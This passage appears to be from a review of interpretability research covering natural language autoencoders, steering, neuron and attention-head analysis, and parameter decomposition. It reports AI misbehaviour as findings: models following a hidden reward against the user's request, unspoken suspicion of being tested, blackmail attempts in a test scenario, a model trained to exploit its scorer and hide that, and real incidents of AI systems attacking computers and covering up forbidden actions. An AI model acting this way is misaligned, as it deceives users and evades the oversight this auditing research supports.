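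The false start has been tried only on this small model, with a fifth of the documents Anthropic used, and larger models may behave differently. The NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims than either of these NLAs, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. The judges and texts differed, but the comparison also suggests that FVE is a poor indicator of truthfulness. The decline in truthfulness after an honest start is better established, since Lek and colleagues saw a similar decline in three models.

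### Editing a description to change the output

None of this tests whether the target uses what a description mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did so by editing descriptions and turning them back into activations. They returned to the couplet about the rabbit, this time with Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference:

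$$\Delta = R(\text{edited text}) - R(\text{original text}).$$

They added $\Delta$ at that one token. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used an NLA for the layer in which Lindsey and colleagues had earlier located the planned rhyme.

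The result shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model's output. The result is weaker evidence that the verbalizer read the plan from the activation, because $\Delta$ depends only on the two texts. The same edit might have worked if a person had guessed "rabbit" from the poem and written a similar description. Adding a "mouse" direction could also simply make the model more likely to write "mouse".

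In a second experiment, the prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions of a token at the end of the reward rule, then steered the model with the average difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited descriptions. The model gave odd numbers much more often than when steered with a random vector, and it always answered with a number. The edit didn't insert the new answer directly, so its effect probably depended on some representation of the rule.

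Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret that representation as the model's belief about what is rewarded. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that the model might respond the same way if the vector worked like an added instruction or changed the model's tendency to produce certain outputs. The experiment is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers say the result does not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

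### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

Anthropic has mainly used NLAs in practice to look for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if the description of at least one token referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive coding and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% on real conversations. In the destructive coding test, the model never said it suspected it was being tested.

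The researchers could not directly check what the model believed, so they changed things that should affect its beliefs. Steering towards evaluation awareness raised the measured rate of awareness on all six tests, and steering against it lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven tests, though several of the differences were small enough that they could be noise.

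The low rate on real conversations makes it unlikely that the NLA mentions tests at random. The measure uses 50 descriptions per response, so even one baseless mention per thousand descriptions would flag about 5% of responses. But the measure also misses cases. In the blackmail scenario, it flagged fewer responses than those in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

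*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that all these results would also be expected if the activations recorded only that a prompt looked artificial or was formatted like a benchmark. The verbalizer is a copy of the target, trained on the same text about benchmarks. It could recognise the format of a SWE-bench problem from the activation and add "evaluation" itself, even if the target had not inferred this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could make inferences beyond what the activation encodes, though they think this is less likely when it is given one activation instead of the whole text.

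The checks also do not show that awareness changes what the model does. In a more direct test, Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail more often after words such as "fake" and "fictional" were deleted from its J-space.

### Using descriptions as hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across tokens, and confirming anything important by other means. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. In another case, attribution graphs supported an NLA's account of why the model had ignored a tool's wrong answer.

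The advice fits the measured error rates, but the most reliable claims, those about theme, are the least informative because a reader can usually get the theme from the text itself. A claim that recurs across neighbouring activations may still be wrong, since those activations contain information from much of the same text and could prompt the same wrong inference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that SAE features generally supported the descriptions. But both methods learn to reconstruct the same kind of activation, so their agreement shows only that the information is in the activations.

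NLAs helped in an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored it, and to hide that it was doing so. According to Anthropic, AI auditors with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% using other tools. However, descriptions from an NLA for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the motive behind them.

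These methods did not help with behaviours that arose naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of unexpected behaviours and tested their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when its parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". AI agents then had to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Agents with access to an NLA, an activation oracle or SAE features were no more accurate than agents that read only the transcript. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies.

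The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But among the edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of cases. An auditor could read about the parameter names and the wrong range without learning that one caused the other. The researchers suggest that tools do better on specially trained models because a hidden motive stands out when the prompt doesn't mention it, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt.

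The comparison had to exclude interventions, since editing the prompt or the activations would have come close to running the experiment being predicted, so NLAs could still be useful for deciding what to test. But the same paper reports that, for all four case studies it examined from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, including the Russian replies, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Before crediting a verbalizer with a discovery, a researcher should therefore check whether a model that reads only the transcript would have suggested the same thing.

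## Starting from neurons and weights instead

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and verbalizers all interpret the model through a second trained network, which makes errors of its own. Some researchers therefore study the model's own MLP neurons, attention heads and weights instead. Neurons and heads also stay the same when someone repeats the analysis, whereas sparse autoencoders that start from different random weights can find different features.

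### What a neuron computes

An MLP neuron in most current language models has three fixed vectors. The gate vector $g$ and the input vector $u$ each take a dot product with the residual stream $x$, after the usual rescaling, and the neuron then adds a multiple of its output vector $w$ to the stream:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)\,w, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns very negative ones into nearly zero. If $g\cdot x = 3$ and $u\cdot x = 2$, the gate is open and the neuron adds $5.72w$. If $g\cdot x = -3$ instead, the gate is closed and the neuron adds only $-0.28w$. If $g\cdot x = 3$ but $u\cdot x = -2$, the neuron adds $-5.72w$. A neuron can therefore push the stream in opposite directions, and some researchers describe these two "poles" separately.

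A neuron is a unit of computation by construction, because SiLU acts on each neuron's value separately. Rotating the values inside an MLP would therefore change what the model does, unlike rotating the residual stream.

A unit of computation may carry out only part of a step in the model's reasoning. In a simpler network whose neurons replace negative numbers with zero, one neuron might output $x$ when $x$ is positive, and another might output $-x$ when $x$ is negative. Together they compute the absolute value of $x$, which neither computes alone. A neuron can also compute something that the model never uses. If an MLP neuron in the two-number model computed the truth value $a$ but wrote it where no later layer reads it, a correct description of that neuron would not explain any of the model's answers.

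### The case against neurons

Early work on language models found neurons hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) describes a neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An older example is a neuron in a vision model that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata recalls two measurements from 2023. Anthropic's raters scored neurons in a one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

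Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated features polysemantic, and superposition became the leading explanation for such neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes how neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a model stores two features in two neurons, one along $(1, 1)$ and the other along $(1, -1)$. The directions are perpendicular, so the features fit without superposition, but each neuron responds to both features.

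In 2025, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reported that neurons in the vision model AlexNet were less complete and less interpretable than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. But AlexNet is an old model, and Cammarata argues that old architectures are part of the problem.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that earlier work had put neurons at a disadvantage by comparing SAE features with the coordinates of an MLP's output. These are coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special status, and each mixes the contributions of thousands of neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' own activations, before the model multiplies them by the output vectors.

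They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement with four sentence templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars" followed by "have" or "has". For each template they selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, then tested the selection on 40 other pairs. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by setting all other neurons to their average activations. They also set the circuit's neurons to their averages instead, which should remove the model's preference for the correct verb form.

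Circuits of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features until Arora and colleagues changed how they selected neurons. Their original method, integrated gradients, averages gradients over several points between the two sentences. The new one, RelP, holds attention patterns and gates fixed, so that a single gradient is enough, and scores each neuron by

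$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $v(x)$ and $v(x')$ are its activations on the two sentences and $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. With this method, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, and the circuits were about as small as those made of SAE features. Llama has more than 450,000 neurons at each token position.

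A neuron's score depends on the baseline. If the baseline for "The parents" is the neuron's activation on "The parent", a neuron with an activation of 5 on both scores zero, although it may be essential for recognising that a verb comes next. If the baseline is zero, the same neuron scores 5 times its gradient. Arora and colleagues found that neurons also compared well with SAE features with the zero baseline, so their comparison doesn't depend on matched pairs. But the two baselines may produce circuits with different neurons, so a researcher has to decide whether to ask what makes the verb plural or what produces the verb.

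The 200 neurons are also only part of the mechanism. When Arora and colleagues tested a circuit of neurons, they left the attention heads running normally, and attention carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. The comparison with SAEs on MLP outputs is still fair, since attention ran normally for both.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the two-step recall experiment of Lindsey and colleagues, in which a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. In Llama, they found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as identifying the city's state, and steering these sets changed the answer. This is good evidence that neurons can replace transcoder features in that case. However, the units that make sense to a reader are sets of neurons, and someone has to decide which neurons belong together.

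### How many neurons have one job

Cammarata claims more broadly that most neurons in modern models can be understood individually. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata also disputes the classic evidence for superposition in vision models. In 2020, he and Olah described a circuit in InceptionV1 where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they took this as a sign that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to use. He now says that no later neurons use that combination. If he is right, one of the founding examples of superposition was a feature that researchers could decode but the network did not use. He also trained versions of InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, without changing its size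 or training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of one kind of car, but did not mix unrelated ones.

According to Cammarata, most neurons that still look polysemantic first responded to one thing and later came to respond to related things too. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" extended first to "diy" and later to the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never occur together. This account is plausible, but it makes the 90% figure hard to check. Many pairs of triggers can look related once someone knows that the same neuron responds to both, so a fair test would also have judges rate random pairs. Cammarata himself says the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing. His Titanic neuron,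 for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Deleting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%.

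For a neuron's stronger activations, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones respond to it, then grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. This method is more informative than grouping the texts on which a neuron is active, because two texts that look unrelated may involve the same computation.

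AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. A judge model given a description could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text is seldom close to a neuron's subject. The 95% figure can also mislead readers about how useful a description would be for monitoring. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time about both kinds of passage. For every passage it flags correctly, it will flag about 50 others by mistake.

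A second test measured whether the description was good enough to replace the neuron. Tigges and colleagues deleted the neuron, had a model predict its strong activations token by token from the description, and inserted the predictions in its place. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The test is more demanding than most of those used for SAE labels, because the predicted activations have to work inside the model. But it mainly checks when the neuron is active, and gives less evidence about what its output does.

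### A smaller share but a larger number

The result about weak activations came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if their loss may rise by 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families of dense models, which are models without separate experts. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

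| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Goodfire's model has one expert that is active on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With that expert included, they kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%, by inneratom-ai's calculation. Ranking all the active neurons together would reduce this to 12%.

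The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends only legal texts to one expert, a neuron in that expert will seem to respond only to legal texts. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

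These figures are compatible with the 200-neuron circuit of Arora and colleagues, which has to preserve only one choice, between two forms of a verb, while all other neurons keep their average activations. The 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma model have to preserve its predictions on every kind of text with the others set to zero. A short explanation of one behaviour may therefore be possible even when a complete explanation of a single token is too long for anyone to read.

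A small rise in average loss can also hide a large rise on a few tokens. If deleting weak activations nearly quadrupled the loss on 1% of tokens and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by only about 2.9%, assuming the loss had been equal on all tokens. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) recalls that interpretability was meant to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. The few tokens with much higher loss may be the ones that matter for that purpose.

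### What a neuron writes

Most labels for neurons come from the texts that activate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead used the J-lens to read what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active when the model recalls a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron's output promotes the word "John". An automated description of when the neuron is active did not include the name.

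The example also shows why the two poles matter. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds a multiple of $-w$, and decoding $w$ itself into words would describe the wrong pole.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This supports interpreting neurons in different layers the same way, although earlier work had suggested that the model's representations change from layer to layer.

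The 1% figure bears on a narrower question than the old objection did. A neuron always adds the same vector, apart from its sign and size, so other parts of the model have to distinguish the evangelist from the software. The J-lens can also miss information that the model uses, such as Claude's count of characters in a line, so a neuron's output may contain more than the word the lens shows.

Facts remain spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

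### What an attention head looks for

Neurons belong to MLPs, so describing all of them would still leave out attention. A head decides where to attend by computing a score $r^\top \Omega s$ for a query token $r$ and each earlier token $s$, where the matrix $\Omega$ combines its query and key weights. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, rewrites this score as a sum:

$$r^\top \Omega s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(r\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot s).$$

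The vectors $u_k$ are perpendicular to each other, as are the vectors $v_k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pair $(u_k, v_k)$. The head therefore gives a high score when the query token contains $u_k$ and the earlier token contains $v_k$. These singular vectors can be computed from the weights alone, without training or labelled examples.

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked when these vectors match the features a head responds to. They trained a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions and one attention head, which had to attend to a token whenever the query contained feature 0 and the token contained feature 1. After training, $\Omega$ had one large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along those two features. The result was the same with 100 features in 50 dimensions, where the head had to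 detect 20 pairs of features. Training also made the features the head had to detect nearly perpendicular to the others, which reduces interference.

They prove the match is exact for a single pair if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise the singular vector is a corrected version of the feature. Suppose the query tokens can contain two features, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the head should respond only to the first. The theorem gives the singular vector $(0.8, -0.6)$. Its dot product with $x_2$ is zero, so the head ignores the second feature completely, but its cosine similarity with $x_1$ is only 0.8. The direction a head reads can thus differ from the direction in which the model stores the feature, because the difference lets the head ignore other features.

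Nobody knows a real model's features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested the theory's prediction that only a few singular vectors should account for the attention on any one prompt. They found evidence of this in GPT-2 and Pythia, which supports the theory indirectly. Singular vectors also become ambiguous when two pairs have equal strength, because any rotation of the two describes the same matrix. The method explains where a head attends but not what it copies from there, which depends on other weights.

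### Splitting up the weights

If one step of a model's computation involves several neurons, perhaps in more than one layer, then neither single neurons nor attention heads are the right units for studying it. Parameter decomposition looks for units that need not match individual neurons or heads. It writes the model's weights as a sum of components, chosen so that only a few are needed on any one input.

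The two-number model shows the appeal of decomposing weights. Its final weights are $(0, 1)$, so it uses $b$ and ignores $a$. Any SAE or probe trained on the activations can find $a$, because the activations contain it. A decomposition of the weights need not include a component that reads $a$, because the weight on $a$ is zero.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). The method splits a network's weights $\theta$ into components $P_c$ by minimising three losses. The first, $\lVert\theta - \sum_c P_c\rVert^2$, pushes the components to add up to the original weights. The second penalises any change in the output when the network runs with only the components that matter most on an input, as estimated from gradients. The third favours simple components, whose matrices read and write only a few directions.

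The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks: one that stored more features than it had dimensions, one that computed more functions than it had neurons, and one that spread its functions over two layers. But it needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. It also relied on gradients, which can give a poor estimate of what happens when a component is removed entirely.

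*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each weight matrix into pieces that read one direction and write one direction. Small additional networks estimate the importance $g_c$ of each piece on each input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each piece by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. A piece with importance 1 always stays in full. A piece with importance 0 may stay, disappear or shrink by any amount, so the network has to work in all of these cases. A further penalty keeps most importances near zero.

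The random numbers catch errors that deletion would miss. If one piece adds 3 to the output and another adds −3, deleting both changes nothing, so both seem unimportant. Multiplying them by 0.5 and 0.9 gives 1.5 − 2.7 = −1.2, which shows that they matter. The random numbers also make it harder for the networks that estimate importance to replace the model's computation with their own, for instance by keeping only the piece that produces the right answer, because the other pieces may return at any strength and the output must still be right.

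This version recovered the mechanisms of the toy networks more accurately and worked on slightly larger networks. Christensen and Riggs later extended it to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) and found pieces of GPT-2 Small related to concepts such as golf and basketball, though this is far from a complete account of even this small model.

Parameter decomposition also brings back some of the problems it was meant to avoid. Its components are learned, so they depend on the training penalties, the number of components and the texts used. If a behaviour never occurs in those texts, the training objective does not favour separating the weights responsible for it. With the stochastic version, researchers also have to group the small components into larger mechanisms, and they still have to work out what each mechanism does.

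### Less decomposition, more particular problems

Lindsey (December 2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing main aim of understanding models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the previous year, the team had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that a model doesn't express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues more basic research on how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

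Lindsey's reasons include real incidents in which AI systems attacked other people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. These are reasons to want useful results soon, but they don't show that a full decomposition is impossible.

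Neurons can be useful for detection and steering without a complete description of the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models by what activates them and what they output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is expected, because training finds the direction that best separates the examples, while a neuron's directions are already fixed. For steering, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

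Fine-tuning doesn't replace a model's neurons, so Shone and Dunlap could also compare each neuron before and after fine-tuning. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. As with verbalizers, success on such models may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model's failure to answer was poor evidence that the knowledge was gone.
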